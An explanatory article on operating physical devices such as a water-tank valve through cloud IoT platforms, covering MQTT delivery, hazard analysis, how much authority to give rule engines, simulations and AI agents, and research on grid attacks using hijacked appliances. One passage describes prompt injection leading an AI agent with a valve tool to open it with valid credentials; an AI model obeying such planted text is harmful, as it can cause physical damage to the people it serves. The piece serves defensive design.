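# Controlling physical devices through cloud Internet of Things services: how it works and how to make it safe

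## How a cloud service moves a physical device

Cloud control of physical devices means operating equipment such as valves, heaters, locks and motors by sending messages through a hosted internet service. Equipment connected to such a service is commonly called the Internet of Things (IoT). For example, a phone app can switch off a lamp in another city, and a program can fill a farm's water tank overnight.

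Industry has used computers to run machinery for much longer. The computers and controllers behind industrial plant and infrastructure are called operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, says in its 2023 guide to OT security that these systems were originally isolated and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols, but that cheap internet and wireless equipment is now replacing the older technology. NIST puts the usual lifetime of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computing, so a valve controller installed today may well later take commands from software that does not exist yet.

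### The parts, and a water tank

For example, a 1,000-litre tank has an inlet valve that lets in 40 litres a minute when open, and people draw water from the outlet at times nobody can fully predict. In normal operation the tank holds no more than 800 litres. At 900 litres, the rising water tips a float switch that cuts the current to the valve, whatever the software has commanded. If the valve stayed open and nobody drew water, the tank would take 20 minutes to fill from empty to 800 litres, another two and a half minutes to reach the float switch, and two and a half more to reach the brim.

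The valve is an actuator, a part that changes the physical world when it receives a signal. A sensor measures something, in this case the water level. A microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, reads the sensor and switches the valve. The program stored on it is called firmware. Many small devices have no internet connection of their own. They communicate by cable or short-range radio with a gateway, a box on the site that connects a group of them to the wider network.

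The gateway connects to the cloud IoT platform, a hosted service that identifies devices, carries messages to and from them and stores their state. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a platform with a registry that gives each device an identity, a broker that relays messages, and a "device shadow" that records the state an application has requested for a device and the state the device last reported. Most platforms use a messaging protocol called MQTT, in which programs and devices publish messages to named topics and subscribe to the topics they need. The last part is the application, the program that determines that the valve should open. It may run on a phone, on a company's servers or inside the platform.

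### One command, from request to report

At every step of a command's journey somebody relies on a party whose work they cannot check on the spot.

To reach the tank, a command needs a connection that the tank's microcontroller has already opened to the platform and kept open. According to AWS's *X.509 client certificates*, the platform requests the device's certificate (a digital identity document), looks it up in a register, and asks the device to prove that it holds the matching private key. The key can always stay in secure storage on the device. Once the device has proved that it holds the key, the platform can treat the connection as the tank's, as long as the owner has kept anyone from copying the key.

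The server should also prove its identity to the device, a step that is easier to forget. *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019), the OASIS standard for the protocol, warns that MQTT "is not trust symmetrical" under basic authentication, because the device cannot check that the server is genuine. An impostor server that collects a temperature sensor's readings is a privacy problem, but one that can open a valve at will is worse. The usual remedy is TLS, the encryption that also protects web browsing, in which the server presents its own certificate for the device to verify. Once connected, the device subscribes to a topic, such as "tank-1/valve/request", and waits.

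The application then sends a request to open the valve for five minutes, along with its own credential. The platform checks the credential and then the policy attached to it. On AWS, the customer manages credentials and policies, and the broker authenticates each device and grants or denies access as those policies specify. The tank's owner therefore trusts AWS to enforce the policy, but AWS will enforce it even if it was written carelessly. Anyone who steals the application's credential can do whatever the application is allowed to do.

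The broker forwards the message to every subscriber whose subscription matches the topic. It does not check the content, so it forwards a request for five hundred minutes just as it would a request for five. OASIS also points out that a connected device has "a transitive trust relationship" with every other client that may publish on the same topics. Because the firmware acts on whatever arrives at "tank-1/valve/request", the device's owner is trusting every program with permission to publish there, including any test script that a contractor left running.

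AWS's *Feature and device interactions in managed integrations* describes how a light bulb's firmware handles a command. One part of the firmware receives the message and passes it to a second part, which parses it and looks for the function registered for that command. That function calls another one that controls the hardware. On the tank, the hardware function would switch on one output pin of the microcontroller and start a five-minute timer. At this step, the owner relies on the firmware's author and on whoever can send the device an update.

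The pin supplies only a few volts and very little current, so it drives a relay or transistor that switches the valve's own power supply. Current through the valve's coil lifts a plunger against a spring and lets water flow. When the current stops, the spring shuts the valve. Nothing at this stage checks anyone's identity, and its safety depends on the people who chose and wired the parts. The coil responds to current from any source, including a short circuit, and if the relay's contacts weld together, the valve stays open even after the firmware switches the pin off.

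The firmware then publishes a result to a response topic, the platform records it, and the application reads it. The application now has to trust the device. AWS's *Mechanisms for IoT commands, control, and configuration* distinguishes a confirmation that an instruction arrived from one that "confirms what the device did", and gives the example of a bulb that "actually turned on". This slightly overstates what the second kind shows, because in the firmware just described the result is whatever the function returned. If grit has jammed the valve, a function that only switches a pin will still return success. The level sensor gives better evidence, because a minute after the valve opens the tank should hold about 40 litres more, minus whatever people have drawn.

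### Open loop, closed loop and setpoints

"Open for five minutes" is an open-loop command. NIST defines an open loop as one where established settings control the output, and a closed loop as one where the output affects the input to maintain the objective. At 40 litres a minute, five minutes adds 200 litres and takes the tank from 600 to 800, as intended. If the application had the wrong level and the tank already held 800 litres, the water rises until the float switch cuts the valve off at 900. If the water pressure rises and the valve passes 50 litres a minute, the same command delivers 250 litres.

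A closed loop measures the tank's level and stops filling at 800 litres. Either the cloud application or a controller at the tank can run this loop, and the choice affects most of the design. If the application runs it, the application controls the actuator directly. It reads the level over the internet, sends "open", and sends "close" when the reading reaches 800. If the controller runs the loop, the application sends it only a setpoint, the target value to hold. The controller's firmware might then open the valve when the level falls to 750 litres and close it at 800, with no further messages from the cloud.

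Ordinary internet delay is harmless to this tank, since a two-second lag lets in only an extra 1.3 litres. But if the connection drops when the level is almost at 800 and the valve is open, the "close" message never arrives, and only the float switch can prevent an overflow. Faster processes, such as balancing a motor, cannot tolerate even the ordinary delay and should not be controlled through a data centre. NIST gives cycle times for control loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes, and notes that some systems need the computing as close as possible to the sensors and actuators to act on time.

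When the cloud sends a setpoint, the microcontroller keeps controlling the tank during an outage, using the last value it received. The firmware can also reject any target above 800 litres, so fewer wrong commands have physical consequences. NIST describes a related arrangement of nested loops in industrial plants, in which one loop supplies the setpoint for another. A cloud program can run the slow outer loop while the microcontroller runs the fast inner one. AWS lists thermostat setpoints among the sample uses of device shadows.

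Setpoint control, however, depends on a working sensor. If the level sensor sticks at 500 litres while the tank is filling, the local loop keeps the valve open until the float switch cuts the current at 900. The cruder five-minute command, starting from 500, would have stopped at 700. A sensible controller combines the two by holding a setpoint and limiting how long the valve may stay open at a time. Some jobs, such as unlocking a door or dispensing a measured dose, have no value to hold. Software has to command them directly because each is a single act.

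### What can sit at the sending end

A command travels from the broker to the valve in the same way, whatever kind of program sent it. Three kinds of program are common enough to cover here.

The simplest way for a cloud service to decide when to send a command is a fixed rule, such as opening the valve for five minutes if the level falls below 300 litres. AWS's platform includes a rules engine that checks incoming messages against conditions the customer has written and acts on them accordingly. Consumer services such as IFTTT ("If This Then That") do the same for household gadgets. In *Vega*, Al-Safi, Ibrahim and Steenson (2025) list "rigid logic" as a limitation of these services. This rigidity helps when judging whether a valve is safe, because a person can read the rule and list every command it could send. However, the rule cannot detect a false level reading.

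A simulation can also send commands. It is a computer model of the tank that predicts how the level will change and selects an action based on that prediction. If its operators keep it up to date with data from one particular physical system, it is called a digital twin. It might forecast that the household will use 300 litres tomorrow morning and schedule seven and a half minutes of filling at 3 a.m. Its commands become less reliable as the model's match to the real equipment gets worse. If the model assumes the valve passes 40 litres a minute, but scale has narrowed the real valve so that it passes only 25, the tank will gain less than 190 litres instead of the predicted 300.

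The third sender is an AI agent, a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The agent's software passes this list to the model. To use a tool, the model produces a tool call, a structured request such as set_valve(open, 5 minutes), which the agent's software sends to the server to run. The current draft of the MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own interpretation of the situation. The draft requires servers to validate all tool inputs but only recommends that a human be able to refuse a call, so an application that never asks its user for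 approval can still conform.

*Agentic IoT* (2026), a survey of agents in IoT systems, presents a reference design in which agent protocols such as MCP connect the cloud to computers near the site, and device protocols such as MQTT connect those computers to devices such as the valve. Software in between turns the agent's decision into a concrete command. The survey explains that small devices cannot host the software that agent protocols need, and that those protocols do not suit high-frequency sensor data. In the tank's case, the MCP server would hold a credential for the IoT platform and publish the request itself. The platform's access check would then give the same result regardless of what led the model to make the call.

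Al-Safi and colleagues built a working version by connecting a language model to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, wired to sensors and actuators. Users typed requests in ordinary English, the model called the appropriate commands, and the Pi carried them out. The system handled conditional requests without new code on the Pi. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page explains how to connect ChatGPT or Claude to its home-automation software. The model can then control devices that the householder has exposed to voice assistants, and Claude asks permission before using a tool unless the user has chosen to always allow it. Google announced a comparable service for its own smart-home platform on 16 September 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*. Early access was to reach Premium Advanced subscribers within weeks,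 according to Bonk (2026) in *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard*.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike rules and ordinary simulations. In this attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. An agent with a tool for controlling a valve might then open the valve using valid credentials.

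### Why a wrong valve command is worse than a wrong database entry

NIST distinguishes office computing, which manages data, from operational technology (OT), which controls the physical world. The main risk in office computing is a delay to business. The risks in OT include loss of life and equipment, and even the standard fix of restarting the machine may be unacceptable because the process has to keep running. Data errors can also have permanent effects, as when a database error sends a payment that is never recovered. But an administrator who enters 8,000 instead of 800 in a table can usually correct the figure or restore the previous day's backup, while neither step would undo the damage from a flooded basement.

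Physical commands also take time to carry out. The platform may accept the request in a fraction of a second, but the 200 litres take five minutes to arrive. For most of that time, nobody looking at the tank could tell a mistake from a normal fill. If someone does notice the mistake after one minute, though, stopping the flow can still keep 160 litres out.

Conditions can change before a command reaches the device. Suppose the application reads a level of 600 litres at 2:00 and sends a command to fill the tank for five minutes, just as the tank loses its connection. AWS can queue some kinds of message until a device reconnects. At 2:10, someone notices the low level and fills the tank to 800 litres with a hose. At 2:20, the connection returns, the command arrives, and the valve opens. The command was correct when the application sent it, but unless someone draws water in the meantime, the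 float switch will have to stop the filling halfway through.

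## Deciding which devices software may control

An owner can rule out many wrong commands before anyone writes code, by leaving some devices unconnected and limiting what software may do with the rest. The work starts with a list of every actuator the software could reach, including those nobody plans to use. Beside each one goes the worst thing it can do, whether anyone could undo the result, and roughly how long a wrong command takes to cause harm, an interval close to what safety engineers call the process safety time. For a house with the water tank standing above a basement, the list might begin like this:

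| Actuator and command | Worst result | Can anyone undo it? | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank valve, open | Water floods the basement | No, ruined wiring stays ruined | 5 minutes, starting from 800 litres |
| Tank valve, closed | The taps run dry | Yes, by opening the valve | Hours or days |
| Space heater, on | Fire, if a curtain touches it | No | Minutes |
| Front door, unlock | A burglar walks in | No | Seconds, if someone is waiting |
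| Staircase lamp, off | Somebody falls | No | Seconds |

The table includes a lamp because people tend to list its possible harm as "nothing much." The valve has two rows because opening it and closing it can cause different kinds of harm.

The example of five minutes beside the open valve assumes that the float switch, which exists to prevent this harm, has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) advises analysts to keep a dangerous command on the list even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work and because nobody would want the software to send that command even if it did. An owner who dismisses the command as harmless because the float switch will catch it is no longer examining the software.

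### Four ways a command can be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems that software or people control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a ruined basement, and the hazards that lead to them, such as water rising above the brim of a tank. A hazard is a state of the whole system, and it causes a loss only in certain surroundings. The same overflow onto a lawn would do no harm. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing broken parts as hazards. "Valve failure" is only one cause of an overflow, and a tank with a perfect valve will still overflow if the application sends the wrong command.

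The analyst then draws who controls what, and asks of each command how it could lead to a hazard. There are four ways. The controller may fail to give the command, or give it when it should not. It may give it too early, too late or in the wrong order. And if the command has a duration, it may stop too soon or go on too long. For "open the valve", again leaving the float switch out of account, the answers are:

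| How "open" becomes unsafe | On the tank | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The tank holds 250 litres, the household will use 300 in the morning, and no command comes | Open the valve when the level is below 300 litres |
| The software gives it when it should not | The tank already holds 800 litres | Never open the valve at 800 litres or above |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A command from 2:00 arrives at 2:20, after someone has filled the tank with a hose; or "close" overtakes "open", and the valve stays open | Ignore old commands and any that arrive out of order |
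| It stops too soon or lasts too long | From 250 litres, the valve closes after one minute, 10 litres short of the morning's use; or from 600 litres it stays open for 11 minutes, and the water passes the brim after 10 | Keep filling until there is enough for the morning, and stop by 800 litres |

Each rule in the right-hand column reverses an unsafe case, which is also how the handbook derives its constraints. These rules later become the tests that a command must pass before it is sent.

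Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", though each can hold several cases. A number in a command can be too large or too small, so a request for five hundred minutes belongs in the second row even when the tank does need water. If "open" and "close" are separate messages, neither has a duration, so the analysis identifies the same fault as "close, sent too late" instead of "open for too long".

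Each entry has to state the situation that makes the command unsafe. The handbook's example is an aircraft's automatic brakes, which must work during landing but not during take-off, so "brake" by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. The entry must also describe the actual situation, even if the controller has wrong information about it. "Opens the valve when the tank holds 800 litres" is a proper entry. "Opens the valve when it wrongly thinks the tank is half empty" describes one cause, and the method deals with causes in its next step. The table of unsafe commands therefore stays the same if control of the tank passes between a fixed rule, a simulation and an AI agent, even though a stuck sensor might trigger the rule wrongly and prompt injection might mislead the agent.

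### How much authority to give

Once the two tables are done, the owner can choose how much control to give the software. The software can have no connection to the device, advise a person who operates it, act after a person approves, or act alone within limits. For AI software, the most detailed official advice on this choice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, including Britain's and Germany's. The advice is voluntary and meant for owners of critical infrastructure, but much of it applies equally to a household tank.

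**No connection.** CISA and its partners ask owners to check whether an established technology already meets the need before they turn to AI, and the US National Security Agency's summary, NSA (2025), recommends integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. For the tank, a mechanical float valve like the one in a toilet cistern is often enough. It keeps the tank full without electricity, so an owner who wants only that has no reason to use the cloud. Leaving a device out also makes sense where it could do quick, permanent harm and remote control gains little. Google, for example, blocks AI agents from unlocking doors.

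**Advice to a person.** The software reads the tank level and recommends a fill, and somebody turns the valve by hand. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, which has no standing access to the plant. An attacker who takes over the AI system can then read the data and give bad advice, but cannot operate the valve. Bad advice can still cause harm. In the agencies' worked example, a model predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early. They also warn that false alarms distract operators, and that people who rely on the software lose the skill to run the plant without it. They suggest training staff to check the AI's output against a second sensor or their own senses, for example by lifting the tank's lid to see the level.

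**Action after approval.** Requiring a person's approval suits commands that are rare and slow to do harm, provided the person can judge them. A householder who sees only the agent's message, "The tank is low, open the valve?", can't check whether the tank is low without a level reading from another source. Somebody who gets forty such requests a day will start tapping "yes" without reading them, and if an approved command is delayed, conditions may have changed by the time it runs. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. If a pipe below the tank bursts at 3 a.m. with the valve open, and the software has to wait half an hour for a sleeping owner to let it close the valve, another 1,200 litres come in.

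**Action within limits.** The burst pipe case suggests granting authority separately for each command. At worst, closing the tank's valve leaves the taps dry hours later, so software may close it at any time without approval, but might need approval to open it. If the valve fed cooling water to an engine, software could open it without approval but might need approval to close it.

If the owner does let an agent open the valve alone, the time limit should be based on the worst case rather than on the five minutes a normal fill takes. If the tank starts at 800 litres and the float switch is broken, five minutes fills it exactly to the brim, and if mains pressure rises until the valve passes 50 litres a minute, 50 litres overflow. Two minutes would add at most 100 litres even at that higher flow. Because an agent can repeat a command, the total also needs a limit, say two minutes in any hour.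 At the normal flow, a tank that starts at 800 litres would then take a little over two hours of wrong commands to overflow instead of five minutes, and somebody may notice in that time. An ordinary 200-litre fill would take just as long, which hardly matters overnight.

CISA and its partners ask owners to "limit active control" of operational technology by AI without a human in the loop, but do not specify how much is acceptable. They ask for this partly because AI may be too slow for the process and problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI system does control something directly, they want safety thresholds or other points at which a person steps in, and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

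The agencies are more definite about language models. In a table of risks, under reliability, they write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because such models can hallucinate, that is, produce plausible but false answers or data. "Safety" here covers physical harm to people or property but not information security, so the advice does not rule out every use of a language model with a valve. For the tank, a fair reading is that a model may choose when to fill it but may not raise the 800-litre limit or decide that the float switch is faulty and can be ignored. The agencies argue from how language models behave in general and give no failure rates from real plants, so the advice is expert judgement and may become outdated as models improve. It is also easy to follow, because a float switch or a few lines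 of fixed code can make most of these decisions without a model.

### What caution costs

An obvious objection is that all this supervision throws away much of the technology's value. A system that has to wake its owner to approve a 3 a.m. fill is worse than a timer. The agencies themselves list efficiency, lower costs and better decisions among the benefits of AI in plants. Colaluce (2025), in *The solar industry warns*, quotes a figure of €160 billion a year for the benefits of digitalisation in energy. That figure covers digitalisation in general, so it cannot show how much an owner loses by keeping a person in the loop, though there is surely some loss.

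The owner can widen a software agent's authority in stages. The agent starts by only giving advice, and the owner records how often that advice would have been wrong. If the record is good, the agent may act with approval, then alone within tight limits, then within looser ones. CISA and its partners recommend a similar order for testing, starting with purpose-built test equipment, then moving to realistic equipment outside production, and only then to the plant itself.

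A clean record only puts a rough upper bound on the software's error rate. If the chance of a bad recommendation is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent fills is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5 per cent as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. So 200 fills without a mistake are compatible with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, or about five bad fills a year at one fill a day. That is tolerable if the limits keep each bad fill inside the tank, but not if each one floods the basement. A clean record is therefore a reason to stop asking for approval, but a poor reason to remove the limits. It also doesn't measure the risk of prompt injection, because attacks don't happen at random. The count should start again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

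### Harmless devices in large numbers

A list that assesses devices one at a time misses a hazard that arises only when many of them act together. Suppose 10,000 households in one town own the same model of tank, and the vendor's software opens every valve at 3 a.m. Each command passes the rules in the table above. If each household uses 400 litres a day, the town's average draw is under 2,800 litres a minute. The open valves would need 400,000 litres a minute, which the mains could not supply, so pressure would drop for everyone, including the fire brigade.

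Electricity grids have the same weakness. Supply must match demand at every moment. When demand jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. If it falls too far, protective relays disconnect generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated an attacker who had taken over large numbers of internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switched them on together. In a small standard model of the western US grid, a 30 per cent jump in demand disconnected every generator. That took about 90,000 air conditioners of one kilowatt each, or 18,000 water heaters.

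Their most alarming result came from a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. A 1 per cent rise in demand, equivalent to 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded some power lines. As those lines dropped out, others had to carry their load and failed in turn, until 263 lines were down and 86 per cent of demand had no supply. In a 2004 model of the same grid, the same rise took out one line and caused no outage. Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled the controls that contain such failures, so the cascades might be a worst case. They also noted that air conditioners need 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes the rise in demand less sudden.

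A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) added those controls to the simulation. The main one is automatic load shedding, which cuts off selected blocks of customers, never hospitals, as soon as the grid's frequency drops below set thresholds. The simulation also let overloaded lines run for a realistic time before disconnecting. On a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, a 1 per cent jump in demand, or about 822,000 air conditioners, lowered the frequency from 60 to 59.875 hertz and triggered nothing. After a 10 per cent jump, which needed more than eight million air conditioners, the grid shed 5 per cent of its load and recovered. Some harsher attacks split the grid into separate islands but did not cause a general blackout.

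Huang and colleagues found the Polish result hard to believe. Operators have to run a grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any one component, such as a large power station, and a grid run that way should withstand a 1 per cent rise in demand spread over the whole country. They concluded that the Polish grid model had not met that standard. Their study is the better evidence on blackouts because its model includes equipment that real grids have, although the operator's confidentiality terms prevent outsiders from checking it. Shedding 5 per cent of the load on the grid Huang's team modelled would still cut off customers who use about four gigawatts. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, confirmed that existing protections stop most simple attacks of this kind, but found that a better-informed attacker would succeed more often and with fewer devices.

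These studies dealt with appliances that only draw power. Home batteries and solar panels can also supply it, through inverters, the electronics that connect them to the grid. Owners and manufacturers often manage these devices through the cloud. A battery that switches from supplying five kilowatts to drawing five changes the balance between supply and demand by ten kilowatts. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) simulates attackers manipulating many batteries and heat pumps at once, and notes that grids with more wind and solar power have less inertia, meaning less heavy spinning machinery to slow a change in frequency. The same sudden change in power therefore disturbs the frequency more than it would have a decade ago.

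In December 2025, a coordinated attack disrupted renewable energy systems across Poland through control interfaces open to the internet, according to *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), a study of exposed solar equipment. Manufacturers also have a great deal of legitimate control over such equipment. An analysis for the trade body SolarPower Europe found that a targeted compromise of three gigawatts could have serious implications for Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over that amount (Euronews, 2025). Three gigawatts is the combined capacity of five-kilowatt rooftop systems on 600,000 homes. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that every inverter company has "something like a kill switch", normally there for safety or to stabilize the grid. Podewils speaks for European manufacturers, who stand to gain from limits on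 Chinese rivals, but the remote access is not in dispute.

Governments have mostly responded by focusing on who made the equipment. The European Commission has barred EU-funded projects from using inverters and battery converters from countries it calls high-risk, including China. According to S&P Global, the ban starts in November 2026 for projects connected to the grid. The International Energy Agency expects the rule to cover only large installations and leave out most rooftop systems, which are small but numerous (*Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, 2026). Lithuania has instead restricted remote control of inverters since May 2025, and since May 2026 its rules have also covered existing installations.

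A fleet operator can do something similar in the design by capping how many devices one command can reach and making each device wait a random time before it acts. If 200,000 one-kilowatt heaters switch on at random moments over half an hour, they add less than seven megawatts a minute on average, instead of 200 megawatts at once. The delay belongs in the device's firmware, because an intruder in the cloud service could turn off a delay set in the cloud. Even in firmware, the delay protects better against a careless schedule than against an attacker who can send out new firmware, and the IEA notes that malicious software can arrive in a manufacturer's own updates. The list of actuators therefore needs a separate row for the update channel, with a worst case equal to whatever the whole fleet could do at once.

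## Sending a command and confirming what the device did

Each command the owner allows the tank's valve to receive must arrive on time, exactly once and in order, and someone must find out what the valve did. Cloud platforms leave much of this to the customer. AWS's *Start and monitor command executions* says customers are "solely responsible" for deploying commands safely.

In the earlier example, the command "open for five minutes", sent at 2:00 with 600 litres in the tank, waited at the platform until the connection returned at 2:20. If somebody has meanwhile filled the tank with a hose to 850 litres instead of 800, the valve still opens to add another 200 litres. The water reaches the float switch after 75 seconds. If the switch has failed, the water reaches the brim three minutes and 45 seconds after the valve opens, and the last 50 litres run over.

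### What the platform does while the device is offline

Whether the valve opens at 2:20 depends on how the application sent the command. AWS offers five ways to send one. A direct message goes to one device, and the sender gets an error immediately if AWS has detected that the device is offline. Publish-subscribe is the usual MQTT method, in which messages go through the broker. The Commands feature adds a timeout and a status record to each instruction, and lets the owner attach permissions to individual commands. A device shadow keeps a request on record until the device reports the matching state. Jobs sends one operation to many devices at a controlled rate, which suits firmware updates.

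Azure IoT Hub, Microsoft's equivalent service, offers three ways to send a command. A direct method calls a function on the device and waits for its response. A device twin works like a device shadow. A cloud-to-device message is a one-way notification held in a queue of up to 50 messages. The limits in the table come from the two companies' documentation, including Microsoft's *Understand and invoke direct methods from IoT Hub* and *Understand cloud-to-device messaging from an IoT hub*.

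| Mechanism | How long an instruction waits for an offline device | What the sender learns | "Open for five minutes", sent at 2:00, device back at 2:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS direct message | It does not wait | Whether the device received it, within 15 seconds at most | Nothing happens |
| AWS publish-subscribe | Until the device's session expires, 60 minutes by default | Nothing about the device, unless the owner builds a reply | The valve opens |
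| AWS Commands | Until the timeout, which is 10 seconds by default and 12 hours at most | The device's own report, or "timed out" | Nothing by default; the valve opens if the timeout is longer than 20 minutes |
| AWS device shadow | Indefinitely | The state the device last reported | The valve opens if the shadow asks for an open valve |
| AWS Jobs | Indefinitely by default | The report of each device | The valve opens |
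| Azure direct method | It does not wait by default; up to 5 minutes if the sender asks | The device's reply, within 5 minutes at most | Nothing happens |
| Azure device twin | Indefinitely | The state the device last reported | The valve opens if the twin asks for an open valve |
| Azure cloud-to-device message | One hour by default, two days at most | Whether the device confirmed the message, if the sender asks | The valve opens |

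For a single act such as opening a valve, it is usually better to drop the command if the device is offline, because the application can read the level again and then decide again. ClearBlade, a smaller platform, drops every command for an offline device and stores only what it calls configurations. According to ClearBlade's *Sending commands to devices*, a configuration "tells a device what to be", while a command tells it what to do at a specific time.

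That distinction also explains why it is safer to store a setpoint in a shadow or twin than a valve command. If the shadow contains a setpoint of 800 litres, the controller reconnects at 2:20, finds 850 litres in the tank and leaves the valve shut. If the shadow contains "valve: open", the request never expires, and the device can carry it out more than once. When the five-minute timer shuts the valve and the firmware reports "closed", the reported state again differs from the requested one. AWS sends the device that difference, and firmware that acts on every difference reopens the valve.

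Azure does not store notifications of twin changes for an offline device, so the device has to read the whole twin document when it reconnects. Microsoft's *Understand and use device twins in IoT Hub* describes a sequence in which the device connects, subscribes to changes, and then fetches the document. If the device fetched the document before subscribing, it would miss any change made between the two steps. The twin's version number always increases, so the device can ignore any notification that is no newer than the document it fetched.

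Timeouts can also lead an application to repeat a command that is still running. In AWS Commands, a single timeout setting limits both how long a command can wait for an offline device and how long the platform waits for a result. A five-minute fill that reports only at the end exceeds the ten-second default, so AWS marks it "timed out" while the water is still running. If the application treats this as a failure and retries, and each new command restarts the firmware's five-minute timer, the timer never runs out. The device therefore never reports a result, and the application keeps retrying until the float switch cuts the current.

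In AWS, a "timed out" status is provisional, and a later "succeeded" from the device replaces it. The application should therefore treat "timed out" as "unknown" and read the level before it does anything else. A six-minute timeout would remove the false alarm, but it would also let a command start almost six minutes late. It is better for the firmware to report success as soon as it has opened the valve, so that the timeout can stay short, and for the application to check the fill separately. The same approach is needed for Azure's direct methods, because their longest timeout, 300 seconds, is exactly the length of the fill.

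Azure's cloud-to-device messages can repeat for a similar reason. If the device does not confirm a message within one minute, the hub puts it back in the queue. Firmware that confirms only at the end of a five-minute fill may therefore receive the command again while the valve is open. The hub limits deliveries, to ten by default, but it counts only messages that the device explicitly hands back, which a device using MQTT cannot do.

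Platforms also need time to detect that a device has disconnected. In an example from Microsoft's *Communicate with an IoT hub using the MQTT protocol*, a device sends a keep-alive message every 230 seconds, and the hub waits one and a half times as long before it closes the connection. If the network fails just after a keep-alive message, Azure treats the device as connected for another 345 seconds. A direct method sent during that time ends in a timeout instead of an "offline" error. The sender can't tell from a timeout alone whether the command or the reply was lost.

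### How MQTT can make a command late, repeated or out of order

MQTT has three delivery levels. At level 0, the sender transmits a message once without confirmation, so a network fault can lose it. At level 1, the sender keeps the message and can send it again until the receiver confirms it. If the confirmation is lost, the receiver may get the same message twice. Level 2 uses a four-message exchange that lets the receiver recognise a repeat. OASIS suggests this "exactly once" level for billing systems, where a duplicate could charge a customer twice.

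At level 0, a lost "close" leaves the valve open. At level 1, a second copy of "open for five minutes" may arrive four minutes into the fill and restart the timer, so the valve stays open for nine minutes and lets 360 litres into the tank. A toggle command, which opens a closed valve and closes an open one, is worse because the copy reverses the original. Repeats can also disturb the order. If an application sends "open" and then "close", the device may receive "open, close, open, close".

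Neither AWS's broker nor Azure IoT Hub offers level 2, MQTT's "exactly once" delivery, and Azure closes the connection of a device that tries to use it. Level 2 also wouldn't prevent every duplicate command. If an application sends the same command twice, MQTT treats the two as separate messages and delivers each exactly once.

A broker can also store messages for an offline device. In a persistent session, the broker keeps the device's subscriptions and stores messages sent to them at level 1 or 2. A publish-subscribe command sent at 2:00 can therefore reach the tank at 2:20. Microsoft's device software requests a persistent session and level 1 by default, so an owner can end up with a queue without having chosen one. If an application sends "open for five minutes" at 2:00 and repeats it every six minutes because the tank's level hasn't risen, four commands will be waiting by 2:20. Firmware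 that runs them one after another would add 800 litres.

A sender can mark a message as retained, and the broker then keeps the latest retained message on each topic and gives it to every new subscriber. This works well for a level reading, because a phone app can show the level as soon as it connects. But a retained command such as "open for five minutes" may run again every time the microcontroller restarts and resubscribes. According to Solace's *4 Operational behavior*, retained messages are not part of the device's session, so ending the session does not remove them. Azure IoT Hub avoids the problem by not storing retained messages.

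Version 5 of MQTT lets a sender give each message a lifetime in seconds. If the lifetime runs out before the broker can deliver the message, the broker discards it. HiveMQ, which makes a broker, shows that the same setting limits how long a retained message lasts. With a lifetime of 60 seconds, the broker would have discarded the 2:00 command at 2:01.

The device also receives the message's lifetime, minus the time the message waited at the broker. RabbitMQ (2023), an open-source broker project, gives the example of a message with a 60-second lifetime whose recipient reconnects after 20 seconds, leaving 40. Because this is a number of seconds rather than a time of day, it doesn't account for delays after the message leaves the broker. A message held up for several minutes at that stage would still arrive marked "40 seconds left", and the device couldn't tell that it had expired.

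### What to put in the command

The owner can guard against most of these faults by putting more information in the command and having the firmware check it:

```
{
  "action": "fill",
  "number": 318,
  "start_before": "02:01:00",
  "stop_at_litres": 800,
  "max_minutes": 5
}
```

The number lets the firmware detect repeated commands and commands that arrive out of order. AWS's *Device commands* recommends such a sequential ID. The firmware stores the highest number it has acted on and rejects any command with an equal or lower number. If "close" (319) arrives before "open" (318), the valve stays shut when "open" arrives. The firmware has to keep the number in memory that survives a power cut, because otherwise it would accept old commands as new after a restart. If a phone app and a scheduler both control the valve, one service should number the commands from both, because two separate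 counters would not show which command came first.

The start deadline would have prevented the overflow at 2:20, but a sequence number would not have, because the 2:00 command was still the newest one. Microsoft lets the sender set an expiry time on cloud-to-device messages, but a deadline in the command itself also works after the message has left the platform. The device needs to know the time to check the deadline, so a microcontroller that has just restarted and hasn't yet reached a time server should refuse to open the valve.

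Because the command gives a target level, "Fill to 800 litres" has the same effect whether it arrives once or five times, a property programmers call idempotence. Microsoft's *Send messages from the cloud to your device with IoT Hub (.NET)* says the device's software must have this property because the hub may deliver a message more than once. The target would also have stopped the 2:20 fill without any clock, since 850 litres is more than 800.

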